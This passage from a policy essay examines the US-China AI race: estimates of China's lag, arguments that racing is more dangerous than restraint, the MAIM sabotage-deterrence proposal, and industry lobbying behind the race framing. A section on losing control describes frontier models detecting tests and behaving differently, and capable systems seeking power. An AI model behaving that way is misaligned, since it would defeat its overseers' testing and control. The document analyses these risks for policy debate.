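| 2–3 months | Graylin, spring 2026 | Leading models of both countries, with no method given |
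| About 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models against best closed ones |
| 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only |
| About 7 months | Epoch AI | Average gap over time |
| About 9 months | ChinaTalk | Includes American models not yet released |
| "Several months or more" | Chan, April 2026 | Overall performance on industry tests |

The date of measurement alone can explain much of the difference. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model in June that matches an American one from March, the lag that day is three months. If no better Chinese model appears until October, the lag grows to seven months before dropping again. Someone who measures just after each Chinese release will report three months, and someone who averages over the whole period will report five. Graylin observes that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a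 few percent of the American leaders at the time, but the gap would be smallest just after a release.

Epoch's comparison of open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because some American models are open and some Chinese ones, such as ByteDance's Doubao, are closed. Laboratories also use their best models internally before releasing them. ChinaTalk assumes in its estimate that American companies wait longer to release theirs, in which case public release dates understate the American lead.

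The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. A few percentage points can represent a large difference on a test that the best models have almost mastered, because only the hardest questions are left. Laboratories can train for well-known tests, and a model that has learned from another's outputs may match that model on these tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Hacking tests are harder to prepare for and directly relevant to security, but a country can be seven months behind in hacking and two months behind in mathematics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found that Chinese models are easier to trick into harmful behaviour, but this finding concerns their safeguards and doesn't help estimate the lag in ability.

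Graylin's estimate of two to three months is the least reliable in the table because he doesn't explain how he got it. A lag of four to nine months fits the other estimates better. That would not cover a year of safety work, but it is long enough to show that Chinese laboratories follow the frontier rather than set it.

CNBC reported in November 2026 that tighter limits on chips and on copying could widen the gap through 2027, according to Global Times. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who had attacked Amodei's plan in September, is unlikely to understate China's strength, but he told the same state newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He added that China could match or beat the United States in making practical models affordable.

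### Two tracks

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in "The Myth of the AI Race" (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the United States and China are competing on different tracks. Graylin likewise writes that competitors "headed to different destinations" are not in a race. In his view, Americans are sprinting towards superintelligence while China builds AI into its industry.

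The resources on each side fit this description fairly well. The United States has most of the world's computing power, while China has the advantage in electricity. Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Neither advantage is much use without the other, since training a model takes both chips and electricity.

Talent is more evenly divided. Graylin says about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, though this figure doesn't show where they work now. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories have used this talent mainly to save computing power. Many of their models use only some of their internal numbers to process any piece of text. The laboratories also store those numbers less precisely so that the models can run on cheaper hardware.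 American companies use these methods too, but have less need to.

China is strongest in AI adoption, although the figures are hard to compare. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate reported by Global Times, but that includes anyone who has tried it. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads, but one company can download a model many times. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and the Chinese firm Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars. American firms are also ahead in the models that control robots, though China has a clear advantage in making robots in large numbers.

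Graylin uses his own version of the stag hunt to explain the danger of this mismatch. The United States hunts alone for the stag, which is superintelligence, while China collects hares, which are useful products. The comparison fails because catching a stag takes both hunters, and he gives no reason why the United States would need China's help to build a superintelligence. Safety could be a reason, but then the danger of building it alone is that it may destroy both countries.

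People in China also describe adoption as a contest. China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, wrote in August that global competition had moved from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems. It called for China to take the lead in applications, but conceded that the country was short of computing power. In this account, China is trying to win a race to build an economy that runs on AI.

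The tracks overlap. Chips used to answer customers' questions can often help to train models, and the income from those customers pays for more research. Chan reports that Chinese laboratories are working on programming and on tasks that take an AI agent a long time to complete. Companies want these skills for everyday business, but an AI would also need them to do AI research. China could therefore move closer to AGI through its adoption strategy, even if its government never decides to race for it. The government could also change its mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to join the race if the American belief in it takes hold.

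## The argument that racing is the greater danger

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of the hawks' premises for the sake of argument but conclude that racing would still be a bad choice, even for the likely winner. In October 2026 they and Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, set out three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI itself. The papers share two authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

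Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had used game theory to reach a similar conclusion in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous than the nuclear arms race and could also undermine liberal democracy.

### Being overtaken

At most one country can win such a race, and the United States could enter it and lose. An American sprint could give China a reason to sprint too, and Beijing could then pool the chips that its companies now use separately. Precautions also slow a country down, so the one that takes the fewest may finish first, as the trailing team can in the two-team model.

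Rendall and colleagues say little more about this danger, and it is the least convincing of the three as long as China is short of advanced chips.

In a July 2026 paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Brian Jackson argues that a country that loses an AI sprint could pull ahead later if it is even modestly better at managing risk and recovering from disruption. This matters most if AI accidents spread through supply chains and infrastructure, in which case the country that had adopted AI fastest might suffer the most.

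### Provoking a war

A country that expects to be defenceless soon has a reason to fight while it still can. Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American laboratory has handed its research to AI systems that improve themselves, and nobody can say how large the American lead will be in six months. Beijing could wait for better information, but by then it might be unable to resist. An American promise not to exploit the lead would not reassure it much, since nobody could force a dominant United States to keep that promise. Attacking the data centres now could therefore look safer to Beijing than waiting.

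Leaders and thinkers have reasoned this way before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both the Soviet Union and China acquired nuclear weapons.

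Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and either government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. A race would also raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

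Wars can also start because both sides expect to win. Officials can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of AI's abilities are often misleading. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems.

The pressure to automate military decisions is another risk. AI speeds up weapons and cyberattacks, which leaves commanders less time to check a warning or telephone the other side. A government that fears it would respond too slowly may let a machine decide. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and Rendall and his co-authors think weaker states that are losing ground might want such systems. But adversaries can manipulate an AI, and it can miss things that people grasp intuitively. The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne thinks that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents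 might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2024 study in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation, though those models are now well out of date.

Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. AI might also help leaders avoid misunderstandings. Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces against a superintelligence. If he is right, a disarming first strike is unlikely to work, although fear of one could still make an accidental war more likely.

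### Losing control of the AI

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but systems with very different goals can behave the same way during training and may behave differently once they have more freedom. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal could seek power without being hostile to anyone.

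A race leaves less time to solve this problem. If stronger models arrive twice as often, researchers have half as long to study each one before the next. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research and encourages secrecy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a less obvious argument, based on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research aims to show when a system is about to leave that range. Such a warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Racing therefore reduces the value of safety research as well as the time for it.

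Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI takes over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, leaving people little time to check each new generation. They think losing control would be highly likely if anyone did this at full speed. By comparison, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. An official who accepted a 10% risk of losing control of AI would be accepting a risk over 30,000 times as high.

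Solving the alignment problem would not make a race safe. *Against racing to AGI* lists four other routes to catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A malicious group could misuse an obedient AI, or rivals could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could break down one social system after another, and people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had no real control. Protection against these dangers depends partly on laws, institutions and agreements, which take time to build however capable AI becomes.

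The risk of losing control also weakens the argument for racing. A country gains no decisive strategic advantage from an AI that nobody controls. Rapid self-improvement could produce an unbeatable lead, but it would also make a human government less likely to hold that lead.

### Racing and restraint in a worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. An American victory is worth 1 to the United States and a catastrophe is worth 0. A Chinese victory is worth 1 minus enmity, as in the two-team model. Racing brings a 20% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, an 80% chance of winning. Restraint brings a 5% risk and a 50% chance of winning.

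The value of each policy is (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning + chance of losing × (1 − enmity)). With an enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72, and restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71.

| Enmity | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Racing becomes the better policy when enmity is above about 0.48. Near that point, small changes in the other estimates can reverse the result. With an enmity of 0.5, restraint is better if the risk from racing is 21% instead of 20%, or if the chance of winning under restraint is 52% instead of 50%. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (an enmity of 1), racing remains better until the risk reaches about 41%.

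The comparison also depends on the value assigned to a catastrophe. A person who thinks human extinction would be far worse than any rival's victory might set that value at −1 instead of 0. With an enmity of 0.5, racing would then be worth 0.52 and restraint 0.66.

Nobody knows these inputs to within even tens of percentage points. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That result is little help in estimating how likely such an AI would be to cause a catastrophe, and even less help in estimating how much racing would add to the risk. Estimates of the chances of winning are guesses about two governments and many companies. The level of enmity is a political judgement on which reasonable people differ.

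*Against racing to AGI* ranks the outcomes rather than assigning them probabilities. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They then raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because the countries could cooperate on safety. The resulting game is a stag hunt.

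Only the order of the outcomes is meant to matter, but the result depends on the final change, which adds the benefits of cooperation. Without those benefits, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better when the other country races. The argument therefore depends on cooperation being both valuable and achievable.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues share the fear of a race but do not trust voluntary restraint. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of cheating. They expect states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His co-authors had business interests in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an investor, and Alexandr Wang was head of Scale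 AI, which supplied AI developers with training data. The paper also recommends more military use of AI, which could benefit companies in the industry.

A state that feared a rival's project could respond in stages:

1. Spies read the laboratory's messages and find out which project to target.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable anyway, so the developer may not notice.
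3. Open cyberattacks damage cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

A government has less reason to bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the project. The project would be hard to protect. The paper estimates that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

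Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrence already exists but needs upkeep. They want governments to explain which actions would provoke which response, place large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want governments to reach understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

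The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could survive a nuclear attack and destroy the attacker in return. MAIM, however, relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on punishing an attack afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison exposes a weakness in MAIM, since China and the United States could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

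The first difficulty is detecting a dangerous project in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can watch chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek's model of January 2025. They could also mistake a harmless project, such as chips for a national cloud service, for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. If a breakthrough took only days, there might be no time to check, and each government might attack early because it expected the other to. Spying adds to the danger, because information that helps to monitor a rival can also help to overtake it.

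Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these uncertainties, with or without MAIM. They also say that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Their first point is fair, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage makes a false alarm less dangerous, since a government that has prepared attacks has more ways to act on a mistake.

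The choice of threshold is also disputed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks a red line as clear as a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that favours halting frontier AI, stresses that any such policy needs a level of progress that outsiders can recognise and stop in time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, but add that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack.

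But a laboratory can automate its research gradually and in private, so the change would be harder to notice than a power cut. The proposed line falls somewhere between the help AI already gives its developers and complete autonomy, so rival governments could easily disagree about when a company had crossed it.

Critics also fear escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to protect their computers against hackers, missiles may become the only credible threat. Deterrence could also weaken as better algorithms let people build dangerous AI without giant data centres. A group at RAND led by Iskander Rehman argues that the threat may not deter anyway, because a country loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat or is sabotaged by rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend money on defence, and might avoid the riskiest methods.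 They regard early, limited sabotage as a warning that could prevent something worse. This is a weaker claim than that MAIM would stop a bid for superintelligence, and it depends on the other side interpreting the warning correctly.

Other researchers would rather make states less afraid of losing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience, so that a rival's breakthrough need not be decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance. A country can build resilience alone and without threatening anyone, but resilience would help little against a superintelligence as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

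### The hawks' answers

American restraint may simply give China the lead. In the worked example, restraint gives the United States a 50% chance of winning. If China raced while the United States held back, that chance might fall to 25%. With an enmity of 0.5, restraint would then be worth about 0.59, compared with 0.72 for racing. The example can therefore support either side, depending on how China would respond.

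Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share methods for keeping AI under control even without an agreement, since no country benefits when a rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They do not recommend simply stopping. Sharing safety methods requires a smaller sacrifice than a pause, though some of these methods may also make AI more useful and so help a rival to catch up.

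A rival may also be more careless. Slowing down would then do little to prevent a catastrophe, though it would change who caused it. If Chinese carelessness raised the risk under American restraint from 5% to 15%, restraint would be worth 0.72 even with an enmity of 0.3, and racing would be slightly better at 0.75. Chinese laboratories' poor record on published safety tests gives this objection some support. But the objection assumes that China would reach the dangerous stage without American advances to follow, and doing so would be slow and expensive for laboratories short of chips.

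Hawks can also argue that slower progress would delay safety research, which needs powerful systems to study and may one day rely on them to do much of the work. The argument is plausible for technical problems, but only if developers stop long enough to use what they learn. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington would then choose to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

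Finally, the risk of losing control is disputed. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that viruses killed people even when they were hard to imagine. That answers the claim that an unfamiliar danger must be unlikely, but it doesn't show that this danger is likely. They cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be very confident either way. The hawks' case would be much easier to make if racing carried a 1% risk of losing control, but a 50% risk would defeat it on almost any view of China.

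### The self-fulfilling prophecy

If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, an American decision to race could make it start. *Against racing to AGI* calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. Beijing might conclude that it must prevent American dominance and that mutual restraint is no longer possible, even if it still is. Its response would then seem to justify the American decision to race. In the worked example, if a Chinese sprint cut the American chance of winning from 80% to 60%, racing would be worth 0.64 with an enmity of 0.5, and restraint would be better.

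In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. This supports the claim that China was not already racing, but it does not show that American behaviour would cause China to start.

The historical record is mixed on whether talk of a race spurs China to compete. China set out its plan to lead in AI in 2017, before talk of an "AI cold war" became common, so that talk did not create the ambition. Its drive for self-sufficiency in chips is more clearly a reaction to US measures that cut off supplies, but there is no good way to tell how much the accompanying rhetoric added.

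If China did start racing, hawks would say they had predicted it, while critics would say the hawks' policies had caused it. Timing could help to settle the argument. Beijing might, for example, give most of the country's advanced chips to one or two laboratories, restrict their researchers' travel and stop them from publishing models. If it did this soon after Washington launched a state programme to build AGI, that would support the critics, especially if internal party documents gave the US programme as the reason. If it did so after a technical breakthrough during a quiet period in relations, that would suggest China was responding to the technology rather than to US policy.

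A period of real American restraint would be the best test of the claim that the race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim would look wrong if China sped up anyway. If China slowed down, the result would be harder to interpret, because laboratories that rely on copying American methods would slow down even if their government wanted to race.

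## How the race framing entered US policy

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the field by 2030. Transformer cites an early reaction, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS. They compared the contest with the space race and said the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". China's target gave the alarm a factual basis, but Booz Allen also had a commercial interest because it sold services to the armed forces.

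In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government. His testimony is an early case of a company using China as an argument against regulation. It is weak evidence that the argument worked, because Congress had already left social media companies largely alone for years.

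The Pentagon had its own reason to talk about China, since it wanted technology companies to work with the military. After its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The next year Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to help. Also in 2019, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, reported that talk of an "AI arms race" was spreading, mostly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

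### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell computing services to the Pentagon.

In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States was underprepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The members' employers stood to gain from the added spending and the closer ties. The export controls are harder to explain by self-interest, since they cost American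 equipment makers sales and did little for cloud companies.

The commission's clearest link to policy is its people. Transformer cites a Wired report that traced the October 2022 chip controls to several officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the NSCAI and earlier researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

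The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's best machines out of China, so the commission did not invent the policy of denying China chips. Its members and staff probably helped to turn a few measures against particular companies into a general policy. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of the fivefold increase the commission had asked for.

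### AGI in the Biden administration

The Biden administration issued its chip controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so excitement about ChatGPT can't explain them. In Transformer's view, concern about AGI was already part of the motive. After ChatGPT's release, three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas made a lead of a few months seem worth almost any effort. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

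Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, recalls that the aim was to build the largest possible lead, with or without AGI. The two accounts are compatible because chip controls appealed both to officials who expected AGI soon and to those who simply saw China as a military rival.

Besides companies, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also had influence from outside government. It funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay. The AI Now Institute observes that Biden's policy of building data centres, adopting AI widely and restricting chip exports paralleled the industry's lobbying. But Biden also required AI developers to report safety information to the government. His officials accepted the race framing but did not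 conclude that the United States had to give up safety rules.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. Its annual report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top defence priority for the supplies they needed. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, and later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration. The commission's recommendations are not binding, so this one is better evidence that the idea had become respectable than that the government had decided to act on it.

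The comparison had circulated for years. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

### How Trump changed the meaning of winning

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 had proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with the order without asking whether China would do the same. But R1 gave the White House a justification for a decision Trump had already made. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reported at the time that he had promised during the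 campaign to repeal the order on day one.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and less regulation by the states. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the administration treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The plan does use that language, but it defines success in terms closer to a contest for market share: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

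Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", with the stack covering everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the belief in imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Selling an Nvidia chip to a Chinese laboratory helps China win if AGI is close and decisive, but the same sale can count as an American victory if success means market share. The administration could therefore keep the word "race" while reversing part of the policy that Biden's officials had based on it.

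Trump has rarely said what the winner of the AI race would gain. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should, and he answered that "whoever wins AI wins." According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Two weeks later he rejected combining American and Chinese work on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

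On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in government usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the start of a new era. The new term makes a contest over chip factories or office software sound like a race to build a superhuman machine. On 4 December, at the groundbreaking for a TSMC factory in Arizona, he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and promised to keep the American lead. RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026) also quotes him saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

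Supporters of the race have drawn similar conclusions from opposite estimates of who is ahead. The NSCAI wanted the government to do more because it considered the United States unprepared. Schmidt said in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind China, a change from his earlier view, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). Trump opposes a slowdown because, he says, the United States is "leading China by a lot". There can be good reasons to move fast whether a country is ahead or behind, but if supporters favor speed in both cases, a better measurement of the lead is unlikely to change many minds.

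### "When the chips are down"

"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, makes the most detailed case that the industry persuaded Washington to adopt this framing. It traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article in Transformer draws on the same research and follows the argument through advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings, alongside the contracts, appointments and government decisions of the period. Lu accepts that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it, but concludes that the industry has exaggerated China's interest in AGI and made cooperation harder.

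The most conspicuous example is a full-page advertisement that Scale AI ran in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration. In it, the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A code in the advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also warned of Chinese and Russian control of AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

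In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path". He had already co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned about losing control, in the year of the advertisement, so he may have feared where the race was leading even while he profited from it and wanted to win it.

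OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Action Plan applies the argument most widely. It mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including those for more data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright rules for training data. It warns of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025). Google told the government that its "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the idea behind these appeals the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that this idea depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules seriously slow developers down, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Warning that China is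 close behind does not establish any of these assumptions.

Much of what OpenAI asked for in its submission resembles the Action Plan published four months later. The submission could have influenced the plan's details, but Trump had already set the direction in January, when he ordered officials to change policies that might hold back AI.

Technology companies and their executives have also spent heavily on politics. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".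 Meta set up two other super PACs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Several of Trump's appointees came from the same circle of investors and companies. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. These ties gave the industry access, but Trump may also have chosen these people because they already agreed with him.

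### Anthropic against Nvidia

US technology companies disagree about restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic says the United States must deny China advanced chips to stay ahead. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls. Both sides say their preferred policy would beat China, and both would gain financially from it.

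Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, while Trump's was at first closer to Nvidia's. Trump's Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but Trump lifted the ban in 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that it took personal lobbying by Jensen Huang to persuade him, and that Huang argued it was better for China to depend on American chips. This is one of the better-documented cases of a company influencing a government decision. However, Sacks was making the same argument inside the White House, so Huang may have swayed a decision that was already close.

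Nvidia did not win every dispute over chip controls. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a less restrictive approach. Bessent got the rule on remote access in November, days after Huang's resignation. The scandal may have helped him, but he had been campaigning for the rule before it. Asked about the disagreement, Trump said that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong.

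That same month the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, as "national champions". Amar Ujala's *ट्रंप का नया दांव* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that these companies could get faster export licences, official backing abroad and access to federal funding. The plan was meant to persuade foreign buyers to choose American AI over Chinese AI. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, but they can both benefit when the government describes their exports as part of a race.

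### What the lobbying evidence can prove

Documents and spending records prove that companies made the race argument, paid to spread it and stood to gain, but they can't show what officials would have done otherwise. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their minds when he brings up China. Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works". Both are close to the process, but Andreessen may overrate how persuasive he is. Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote "When the chips are down", so his remark is not independent support for the paper.

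Samm Sacks (not David Sacks) of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. This seems to be an exaggeration. In 2025 lobbyists and advertisers invoked China to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Congress did not enact it.

There are other explanations for the policies. He and Heeks attribute the "AI cold war" framing largely to officials and commentators who see AI as essential to national security. On this view, the government had its own reasons to believe this, and companies encouraged the belief. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that each power's strategy depends on its constitution and legal institutions. This fits some of the American record. A president can quickly revoke an executive order or change an export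 rule, but even if he cites China, he needs Congress to pass a law that overrides state laws.

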